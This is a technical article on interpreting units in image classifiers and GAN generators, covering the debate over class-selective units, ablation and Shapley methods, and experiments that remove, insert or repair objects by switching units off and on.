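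The same study also found that removing units that matched a concept well tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing other units. This is hard to reconcile with the later result on VGG-16, where Bau and colleagues found that such units were important for more scenes. However, the two studies used different networks and measures. A unit can be among the top four for many scenes even if removing it causes only a small loss in each, and gains in other scenes can offset those losses. Calling labelled units "important" is therefore ambiguous without specifying whether that means for one scene, for many scenes or for overall accuracy.

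### The dispute over selective units

The 2018 study replied to *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which questioned whether researchers should study selective units at all. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity, its CCMAS for the class that activates it most. Class selectivity compares the unit's mean activation for that class with its mean for all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error increased.

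A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A ResNet trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that more selective units mattered more.

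Morcos and colleagues also found that reliance on individual units can be a sign that a network generalises poorly. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading.

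Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but showed that the loss is concentrated in a few classes. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10 points for at least one scene.

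Such losses barely change an average over 365 scenes, because 23 points in one scene amount to only 0.06 points overall. Selectivity was a good predictor of a unit's largest loss in any one class but a poor predictor of the overall loss. Concept IoU also predicted the largest loss, but less well.

Picking the largest of 365 losses exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some scenes will lose several photographs by chance. The same bias applies to random directions, but removing those did less damage to particular scenes. Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given scene. Removing five units reduced accuracy for the scene by an average of 28 points, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

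The reply works well for networks with hundreds of classes, but less well for the CIFAR-10 and digit networks. With only ten classes, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which should be easy to see.

Part of the explanation may be that the original analysis combined different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested this in small, fully connected networks by removing more and more units in order of selectivity. Across the whole network, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within single layers of the networks with ReLU, removing selective units did more damage. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, so a comparison across layers mixes the effects of selectivity and depth. This doesn't fully resolve the dispute, because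 Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no relationship in the later ones. However, they removed only one unit at a time for that comparison, so other units could have made up for the loss.

Results for later layers also vary. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues found that removing a selective unit slightly improved performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

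The main difficulty for network dissection is that class selectivity and concept matching are different properties. A perfect bed detector is active in bedrooms, hotel rooms, youth hostels and dormitories, so it may be only modestly selective for any one of these scenes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not apply to it.

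### Training networks without selective units

Removing units from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the error that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

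A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and training images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
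| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | about 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at high settings the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that networks don't need class-selective units and can do better with fewer of them.

The networks might have satisfied the penalty by moving the same information from single units into weighted mixtures of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective mixtures. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into mixtures. But in the last two convolutional layers, where network dissection finds most object detectors, the selectivity of these mixtures barely changed, so the class information may well have survived in them.

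The experiment shows that a network can classify images without class-selective units, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. Later work suggests that selectivity has some uses. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training images. It also describes follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks resisted adversarial attacks better, while less selective ones were more robust to natural changes to images.

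### What setting a unit to zero can distort

Ablation can underestimate a unit's importance if other units do the same job. If two units detect snow and either is sufficient, removing one changes nothing. Amjad and colleagues note that in an earlier study, removing two units together often caused a greater loss than the sum of the losses from removing each separately.

Ablation can also overestimate a unit's importance, because zero is a signal to the later layers. If we set a snow unit to zero in a photograph of a ski resort, the later layers receive the value they would normally get from a picture without snow. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", where the replacement value provides false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the image as a different one, or produce a combination of activations that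 never occurred in training.

One way to reduce spoofing, the damage caused by the replacement value itself, is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Any extra damage from another constant must come from the choice of value, because neither constant contains information about the input. In the language model GPT-2-small, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, so most of a typical component's apparent importance came from using zero as the replacement.

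The problem is probably smaller in convolutional networks with ReLU, where units output zero whenever they are inactive. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation damaged their CIFAR-10 networks more than setting them to zero, though Amjad and colleagues found a few cases where the average was slightly less harmful. Zero is thus a reasonable default for vision units, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the value is arbitrary for a network and repeats its main experiments with averages. This check is probably most useful when researchers remove many units at once. For example, keeping only 20 of VGG-16's 512 units gives the later layers inputs very unlike those they received in training.

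### Crediting units in groups

Shapley values deal with overlapping units by measuring each unit's effect in many different groups. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Start with all n units switched off, then switch them on one at a time in a random order and record how much accuracy changes when unit i comes on. The unit's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

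φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [V(S_R ∪ {i}) − V(S_R)]

R is an order for turning on the units, S_R is the set of units that come on before unit i, and V is the network's accuracy with only the given units on. There are far too many orders to test them all, so researchers use a random sample.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied Shapley values to the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. A few filters can therefore be critical for the whole network, even though removing any single unit from AlexNet's last convolutional layer had only a tiny effect on overall accuracy.

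In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to outputs made up of many numbers, such as all the pixels of a generated image. They also applied it to networks with 200 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits with or without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without it, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed. The training method affects how much a network depends on a few units, so the concentration that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 may not be typical.

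The units' contributions to each digit also showed that the network relied on many of the same units to recognise digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9. It needed the fewest units to recognise a 1 and the most to recognise a 9.

Shapley values divide credit among overlapping units but don't reveal the overlap. If either of two snow units is enough on its own, each gets half the credit, as *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows for two identical models. Two units that each supply a different half of the accuracy would get the same values. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the effect of removing both units with the effects of removing each one alone. *MinShap* (2026) adapts Shapley values to measure redundancy directly, but its assumptions may fail when parts of a network overlap heavily or change their behaviour after a removal.

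The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing 1,000 orders for a layer of 512 units takes about 512,000 evaluations of the network, compared with 512 for removing each unit once. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics card to analyse 256 components of a large language model. They also set the units of their digit networks to zero, so testing groups doesn't remove the risk of spoofing.

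### Adversarial attacks on the important units

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels so slightly that people can't see the difference, but the classifier gives a different answer. Bau and colleagues used one to make their VGG-16 classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The attack lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas at places where the photograph showed none of these things.

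They repeated the analysis on 1,000 images with various wrong classes as targets. The units that changed most were those whose removal most reduced accuracy on the original or target class. This supports the ablation results without setting any unit to zero, since the attack changes only the image.

Some agreement was likely, because an attack has to change the scores of the two classes and these units have a large influence on them. The attack evidently didn't spread its effect evenly across all 512 units, though it could have made tiny changes to each. However, the researchers measured the absolute change in each unit's peak activation. If important units also tend to have higher activations, they would show larger changes even if every unit changed by the same percentage. Dividing each change by the unit's normal range would show how much of the effect remains.

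## Switching object units on and off in an image generator

Removing a unit from an image generator changes the picture it produces, rather than a score as in a classifier. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used this to study Progressive GANs, which first learn to make tiny pictures and then gain layers for larger ones. Each generator they examined had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens or churches.

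### Comparing a unit with the finished picture

A generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture x. To study one layer, Bau and colleagues split the generator there into two parts, h and f:

r = h(z) and x = f(r)

Here r stands for the activation maps of all the layer's units. The second part calculates the picture from r alone, so r must contain the information about every tree in it. The researchers wanted to know whether a few units carry that information or it is spread over the whole layer.

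Because a generator's units act before there is a picture, the researchers let the generator finish, ran a segmentation network on the result, and compared each unit's map with the masks of the output. The score is still IoU, but with a different activation threshold:

IoU(u, c) = E_z |(r_u↑ > t_uc) ∧ s_c(x)| / E_z |(r_u↑ > t_uc) ∨ s_c(x)|

t_uc = the t that maximises I(r_u↑ > t; s_c(x)) / H(r_u↑ > t, s_c(x))

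In the first line, r_u↑ is the map of unit u enlarged to the size of the picture, s_c(x) is the mask for concept c, and E_z is an average over random pictures. The second line sets a separate threshold for each unit-concept pair. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one mask reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. Their ratio is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers used one set of pictures to choose the thresholds and another to compute the scores.

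Suppose trees cover 20% of the pixels, and compare two thresholds for the same unit.

| Pixels where the unit is active | Share of these on trees | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The rule selects the second threshold, which gives a score twelve times as high. It thus removes the limit that a fixed threshold puts on scores for large concepts, so researchers can't compare scores from the two methods. The rule also makes a unit's active region depend on the concept. In 2020, Bau and colleagues returned to the top 1% threshold and used it for both classifiers and generators.

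In *GAN Dissection*, a unit counted as matching a concept if its IoU was above 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of the pixels. The second condition is easy to meet for small objects, since most pixels lie outside both masks.

### Object units in the middle layers

The best match Bau and colleagues show is between tables and a unit in the third layer of a dining room generator, with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter. A sofa unit in a living room generator, one of 65 sofa units among the 512 units in its layer, reached 0.29.

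Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, give the counts for four layers of the living room generator.

| Layer | Units | Object units | Part units | Material units | Share of units with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Object units are most common in the generator's middle layers, whereas in a classifier they are most common in the last layers. The generator's late layers mostly handle materials, edges and colours. This makes sense, because a generator starts from random numbers and ends with pixels. The first layer may also be too coarse to match objects, since its maps are 4 by 4 and each value covers 64 by 64 pixels.

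The fall between layers 4 and 7 is mostly because layer 7 has half as many units. A larger share of its units match whole objects (23%, compared with 17% in layer 4), and they cover 13 different objects rather than 11. The number of part units does decline.

Part units are common in all the generators the researchers compared. In the fourth layer of a kitchen generator, units match 34 different parts but only 6 whole objects. In a conference room generator, separate units match people's heads and bodies. The list of concepts somewhat favours parts, because it includes four halves of every object. However, the 2020 work used the same list for classifiers and generators and still found a difference. The last convolutional layer of the scene classifier matched 51 objects and 22 parts, whereas Bau and colleagues report 19 object units and 41 part units in layer 5 of a kitchen generator, the layer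 with the most matches. (These figures are much lower than those for the living room, probably because they count each concept once.) Perhaps a generator has to place the top and bottom of an oven separately, while a classifier only needs to detect that there is an oven.

*GAN Dissection* also compares three versions of a bedroom generator. The second gives the discriminator a statistic for how much the pictures in a batch vary. The third also adds pixel normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position. The last column shows a measure of how much the generated pictures differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

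| Version | Units with a match | Object units | Different concepts | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 167 | 74 | 24 | 7.60 |
| With batch statistic | 189 | 55 | 34 | 6.48 |
| With pixel normalisation as well | 226 | 82 | 33 | 4.01 |

More realistic generators had more matching units. The batch statistic increased the variety of concepts but lowered the number of object units, and pixel normalisation did the reverse. Three generators are a weak basis for a general rule. Part of the increase may also come from the segmentation network, which learned from real photographs and so probably draws better masks when the pictures look real.

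### What people called the same units

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe all 512 units in layer 4 of a living room generator. Each worker saw the pictures that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions.

| Stage | Units |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
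| At least half of the descriptions used the same word | 201 |
| Of these, dissection gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| Of these, most raters in a second survey accepted the label | 149 |

Dissection labeled 104 of the 154 units with the same word the workers used. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for what the workers called a sofa, or "curtain" for what they called a window. The raters also accepted all 201 human labels.

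The five rejected labels may not be mistakes, because people had seen only the 20 strongest pictures for each unit, while dissection used 1,000. One unit was active mostly on sofas in the top 20 but mostly on ceilings in the larger sample, so "ceiling" may be the better description of its overall activity.

Dissection gave no confident label to 47 of the units that people could describe. Some of these units responded to things that the segmentation network has no label for. One was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The generator had evidently copied these bars from its training photographs.

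The acceptance rate is 149 out of 154 labeled units, or 97%. Counting the 47 units without a label as failures lowers it to 149 out of 201, or 74%, which is close to the 71% for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

The check also doesn't test labels for units that people could not describe consistently. If the survey used the same living room generator as the layer counts, dissection matched 245 units in this layer. Only 154 of those are among the 201, so around 90 units had a label but no agreed description. Some of these labels may be correct, since two workers can describe the same half of a sofa in different words. Others may be chance matches.

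### Forcing units off and on

To test whether units that match trees also help to draw them, Bau and colleagues changed the units directly. They chose a set of units U and a set of positions P, and left the rest of the layer alone:

original picture: x = f(r_U,P, r_rest)

ablation: x_a = f(0, r_rest)

insertion: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

Here k holds one constant for each unit. For doors, each constant is the unit's average activation where the generator draws doors. In both cases, the remaining layers produce a picture from the altered values.

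If the units cause trees, trees should disappear after ablation and appear after insertion. The average causal effect (ACE) combines the two:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Each term is the average share of the tested positions where the segmentation network finds concept c. The researchers then divide by the share in unaltered pictures so they can compare common concepts with rare ones.

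For example, suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested positions. Insertion raises this to 50% and ablation lowers it to 8%. The ACE is 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, or 2.1 after dividing by 0.20. Most of this comes from insertion, which added 30 percentage points, while ablation removed only 12 and left two-fifths of the trees in place. A high ACE therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator depends on these units to draw trees. They may be one of several ways to make it draw a tree, so the effects of insertion and ablation are worth examining separately.

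### Finding a small set that works

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so Bau and colleagues had to search for sets. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to test. They replaced the choice with a dial for each unit, α_u, which runs from 0 (leave the unit alone) to 1 (force it completely). At the chosen positions, the layer's values become

partial ablation: (1 − α) · r

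partial insertion: α · k + (1 − α) · r

With α_u = 0.25, for instance, partial ablation reduces the unit's activation by a quarter. Because the dials move smoothly, the researchers could adjust them by the same kind of small corrections that train a network. They minimised

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first part rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large dial settings. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

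If the object is rare, most positions are of little use for this search. We learn little about doors, for example, from a patch of sky in a picture of a church. The researchers therefore trained on equal numbers of two kinds of position: those where the object was present, and those where it was absent but appeared when they set every unit in the layer to k. After the search, they kept the 20 highest dials and set the others to zero.

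Using 20 units is a convention that makes it possible to compare different objects and generators. The penalty shrinks the dials as a group and doesn't tend to turn any of them off completely, so the search doesn't determine how many units an object needs.

The 20 units with the largest dials can differ from the 20 with the highest IoU. A unit might outline trees well but have little influence on later layers. Another might have a lower IoU for trees because it is also active on grass, but still contribute a lot to drawing trees. The search also adjusts all the dials together, so it can find units that have a large effect only in combination, whereas IoU scores each unit separately.

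The two methods are not fully independent, however. Each dial starts at the unit's IoU for the object divided by the highest IoU of any unit. The search can settle on a good solution near its starting point and miss a better one further away, so it may favour units that already matched the object. Repeating it from random dial settings would show how much the starting point matters.

### Removing the trees from churches

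For the 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in layer 4 of a church generator by their IoU for trees instead of running this search. They set the top 20 to zero in 10,000 random pictures. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, leaving fewer and smaller trees. Buildings stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

This experiment tests the labels better than the ski resort experiment does, because the units were labeled first and their labels predicted the effect. But the 20 best-matching units account for only about half of the trees, so other units in the layer must also be able to produce trees.

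The new picture often showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had calculated more of the building than it needed for the original picture, and that removing the tree uncovered the hidden part.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, offer a different explanation based on pixel normalisation. At each position, this step divides the value a_j of every unit by a number that depends on all M units:

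b_j = a_j / √( (1/M) Σᵢ aᵢ² + ε )

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Setting some units to zero makes the divisor smaller, which strengthens the remaining units and therefore whatever else the layer was representing at that position. For example, if the ablated units supplied three quarters of the sum of squares, the divisor halves and the remaining units double.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a conference room generator by removing the 20 units with the largest effect on paintings. Normally, wall replaced the paintings. When they repeated the ablation but kept the divisors in layers 4 to 13 at their original values, a yellow background replaced both the paintings and the wall around them. So the generator filled in the wall only when normalisation could strengthen the remaining units.

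To isolate the effect of normalisation, they combined four pictures. With u for the original units, u′ for the ablated ones, and β and β′ for the divisors before and after ablation, the effect is

ΔY = [Y(β′, u′) − Y(β′, u)] − [Y(β, u′) − Y(β, u)]

This subtracts the change caused by ablation under the old divisors from the change under the new ones. Liu and colleagues describe the result as theoretically guaranteed, but the subtraction relies on normalisation and the rest of the network making separate contributions that add up, which is at best approximately true in a network with many non-linear layers. Keeping the old divisors also gives the later layers combinations of values they never received in training, which might explain the odd yellow background.

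Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that the generator had already represented a complete wall behind the tree. The remaining units must carry some information about the building, or normalisation would have nothing to strengthen. But they might only indicate that a wall belongs there, with later layers adding the windows and bricks once the tree is removed. Liu and colleagues did not test churches, so we don't know how much of the wall behind the trees comes from normalisation.

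The same process can produce unwanted objects. Doors and windows sometimes appeared on the wall nearby when Liu and colleagues removed paintings. They measured the effects of the units at one such place. Before the ablation, paintings ranked first, and windows, curtains and doors also ranked high. These other objects moved up once the painting units were gone. Ceiling lights disappeared more cleanly because the next strongest candidate was the ceiling.

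### Chairs and tables that stay

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tried to remove five kinds of object from a conference room generator's pictures by switching off the 20 units their search had found for each. They measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared across 1,000 pictures. People, curtains and windows mostly disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

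The result also depends on the room. The researchers repeated the experiment for windows in five generators. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes the generator replaced the windows with something similar, such as a painting.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. This explanation fits the cases they report, but they proposed it after seeing the results. One could test it directly by training one generator only on images of bedrooms with windows and another on a mixture of bedrooms with and without them, then comparing how easily the windows can be removed.

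Liu and colleagues looked at how the effect is distributed over the units. Removing at most 20 units made paintings and lights disappear, but chairs remained even after the top 80 were removed. For chairs, the units with a large effect account for no more than half of the total effect, and the rest comes from many units with small effects. Normalisation strengthens those units when the others are gone. This describes how chairs remain in the images, while Bau and colleagues' suggestion concerns why training would produce such an arrangement, so both could be right.

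The kitchen generator's window unit raises the same difficulty, since large windows often appear while it is inactive. A generator unit with a label such as "window" could therefore have anything from a major role in drawing that object to a small one that other units can easily fill.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, argue that single units may be the wrong level to look for meaning, because the activity of many units can be so closely tied that only a group of them can change independently of the rest.

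### Doors on buildings but not in the sky

To try inserting doors, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to a high value at a single position. The maps in this layer are 8 by 8, so one position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the final picture.

Switching on 20 door units at a spot on a building usually produced a door that suited its surroundings. The same units could produce a heavy door in a big stone wall or a small one in a hut, each facing the right way. If there was already a door nearby, it sometimes became larger instead. The units evidently specify that there should be a door, while the rest of the picture determines the details.

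In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried adding a door at every position in 10,000 pictures. They chose the door units by IoU and set each one to its top-1% level. This worked best on buildings, especially where there was already a window. It was nearly impossible to add a door to a tree or the sky.

Bau and colleagues measured how much the inserted values changed each later layer to see where the signal disappears. They divided the change in every unit by that unit's average activity, so that highly active units would not dominate. The change grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. It was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, although the intervention in layer 4 was the same everywhere. So the layers after layer 4 determine whether a door appears, but the researchers could not explain how they suppress it.

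Bau and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator has learned which objects belong together, in this case that doors belong on buildings. A less ambitious explanation is that the generator never had to draw a door in the sky during training, so it never learned to handle strong door units surrounded by sky. The later layers might need support from nearby wall units to draw a door at all, and without it the signal would fade. Both explanations fit the result, but only the first involves something like a learned rule against doors in the sky.

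Besserve and colleagues call an intervention "faithful" if the original generator could have produced the resulting picture. Forcing a unit to a high value may not be faithful, since it can push later units to their limits and cause artefacts. Using average activations for k doesn't fully solve this, because each value is normal for its unit but the 20 averages may never occur together.

Their alternative is to generate two pictures from different random numbers and copy the values of a group of units from the second into the first. These values did at least occur together in the second picture. For doors, researchers could copy the values of the 20 units from a church with a door into the sky of another picture. If no door appeared, unusual values within the group could not be the reason, though the combination of door and sky would still be new to the network.

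### When the segmentation network is wrong

These experiments use the segmentation network both to produce the masks that give units their labels and to count the trees or doors before and after an intervention. An error in the masks can therefore recur in the counts. If the network labels tall hedges as trees, for example, a hedge unit would get the label "tree", and removing it would lower the number of "tree" pixels, which would seem to confirm the label.

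Ablation can also make objects harder to recognise without removing them. If a tree becomes thin and blurred, the segmentation network may stop labelling it as a tree, and all its pixels will count as removed. The 53.3% could therefore be somewhat too high. The network also learned from photographs in which doors are part of buildings, so it might fail to detect a faint door in the sky. Neither error is likely to explain the main results, since the trees visibly shrink in the example pictures and the sky looks unchanged, but the pictures can't confirm the exact figures.

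The risk of wrong labels is greatest with poor generators. Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator whose pictures were badly distorted, and found units labelled "sky", "ground" and "building". For each unit, they then compared the pictures that activated it most with real photographs, and left out the unit if the pictures differed too much. This removed many of the irrelevant labels, but the right cutoff depends on the generator, and the filter doesn't help with realistic pictures that the segmentation network gets wrong.

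Using one segmentation network to label the units and another to measure the effects would make it less likely that the same error affects both steps. People could also compare a few hundred images before and after an intervention and say what changed.

The copying method of Besserve and colleagues avoids segmentation altogether. They repeat the exchange for many pairs of pictures and average the absolute change at each pixel:

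influence map = E |x_hybrid − x_original|

The map shows where in the picture a group of units has an effect and how strong that effect is. In a generator of faces, researchers grouped units with similar maps and exchanged whole groups between pictures. This method needs no list of concepts, but it doesn't identify what a group changes, such as a tree, so someone has to look at the pictures and name it.

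## Repairing and editing generated images through units

Image generators sometimes make obvious mistakes, such as a transparent church or a head with no neck. If particular units cause these mistakes, switching off those units should improve the images without retraining.

### Finding faulty units by eye

Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and, for each unit, looked at the ten that activated it most. They flagged the unit if those pictures had noticeable faults, called artifacts. Finding 20 such units among the 512 in layer 4 typically took ten minutes. They then set those 20 units to zero.

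To measure the effect, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. Both sets go through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and the activations of one of its late layers are summarised by their mean μ and covariance Σ. With r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

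Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both sets have the same mean and covariance, so lower is better.

Zeroing the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when the random units were zeroed.

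The 10,000 pictures in the FID test were chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units. The improvement on ordinary pictures is probably smaller, since zeroing a unit that is barely active changes little. Bau and colleagues write that this simple change beats state-of-the-art generators, but a score on selected pictures can't be compared with scores on random ones. The selection may also exaggerate the fall in FID, because pictures that strongly activate the same few units are an unusual sample, which zeroing those units could make more typical even without removing any faults. The raters' preference is better evidence that the pictures improved.

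### Finding them automatically

Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the human inspection. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, calculated the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. Picking 20 units at random would find fewer than one flagged unit on average.

A high FID can also mean that a unit responds to something uncommon. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that one unit in a church generator had the fifth-highest FID among 512 units, although its pictures looked natural. Their proposed method is essentially network dissection with "artifact" as the concept.

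Masks of the artifacts are hard to get. Tousi and colleagues labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or faulty and trained a classifier to distinguish normal pictures, faulty pictures and real photographs. They used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision, to mark the probable fault in each picture. A unit's "defective score" is its IoU with these masks, averaged over the faulty pictures, with the usual activation threshold of 0.5%.

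Removing the 20 highest-scoring units from one layer fixed some faults but not others. For example, it left a texture error in the church generator's images, which the researchers fixed by removing 15 units they had picked by hand for that error. Removing more units eventually damaged the trees and buildings too.

Their final method therefore makes smaller changes in several layers. In each of the first six layers, it takes the 20% of units with the highest scores and multiplies their activations by 0.9 × (1 − score), with the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. The table shows the FID for 1,000 faulty pictures from each of three generators.

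| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective scores removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Six layers corrected | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

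The automatic method from 2018 worsened the faces more than removing random units did. The six-layer correction closed 94% of the gap between faulty and normal pictures for churches and 64% for bedrooms, but only 23% for faces.

People who looked at 500 corrected pictures from each generator rated about half of them (47% to 55%) as normal and most of the rest as improved. Some might have passed as normal on a second look without correction, and the figures include no control group to rule this out.

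The correction sometimes removed people's glasses along with the fault. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned something undesirable. If it treated glasses as a sign of a faulty picture, Grad-CAM would mark them as artifacts, and units that draw glasses would get high defective scores.

The method helped much less with newer generators. On 100 faulty faces from StyleGAN2, a 2019 design, the FID fell only from 117.91 to 113.08. The classifier had learned from the older generator's mistakes, which may partly explain this.

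### Painting with units

Turning units on or off can also edit a picture. In 2020, Bau and colleagues presented a painting program whose brushes add objects such as trees, doors and domes. Each brush controls the 20 units with the highest IoU for its concept. A stroke turns these units on at the chosen place, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, a user painted a dome over the steeple of a church, and the generator produced a dome that suited the building.

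The user doesn't have to match the colours or the perspective. As with the inserted doors, the later layers compute the details from the unchanged units nearby, and training has adjusted these layers to turn such combinations into realistic pictures.

However, the user has limited control. The door brush does almost nothing in the sky, and the user can't specify a particular door. The strokes are also coarse, because a single position in a middle layer covers a large square of the picture.

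### Single channels in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 turns its random input into "style parameters", one for each channel, which set how strongly that channel varies. The version for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 6,048 parameters for channels that shape the picture and 3,040 for converting the result to colours. Adjusting a parameter changes its channel across the whole picture, whereas a brush stroke changes it in one place.

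Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, labelled these dials by their effects. For each one, they calculated which pixels would change most if it were turned slightly, and compared those pixels with the regions that a segmentation network had found. With G for the most affected pixels and M for a region such as "hair", the score is

overlap = |G ∩ M| / |M|²

A separate threshold for each region makes G and M the same size, which avoids the ceiling that a fixed threshold puts on IoU. A high overlap is also evidence of cause and effect, because G shows what the dial changes rather than where a unit is active.

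Dividing by the square of the region's size strongly favours small regions. If an ear covers 10 squares of the grid and hair covers 200, a dial with three of its ten most affected squares on the ear scores 0.03 for "ear", while even a perfect match with the hair would score only 0.005. The main safeguard is that a dial counts as local only if the same region scores highest in most of 1,000 pictures and does so at least twice as often as any other region.

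By this test, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) were local in a generator of faces, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. The faces were all cropped and aligned in the same way, which may make it easier for a channel to specialise in one feature. Many channels are surprisingly specific. For example, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

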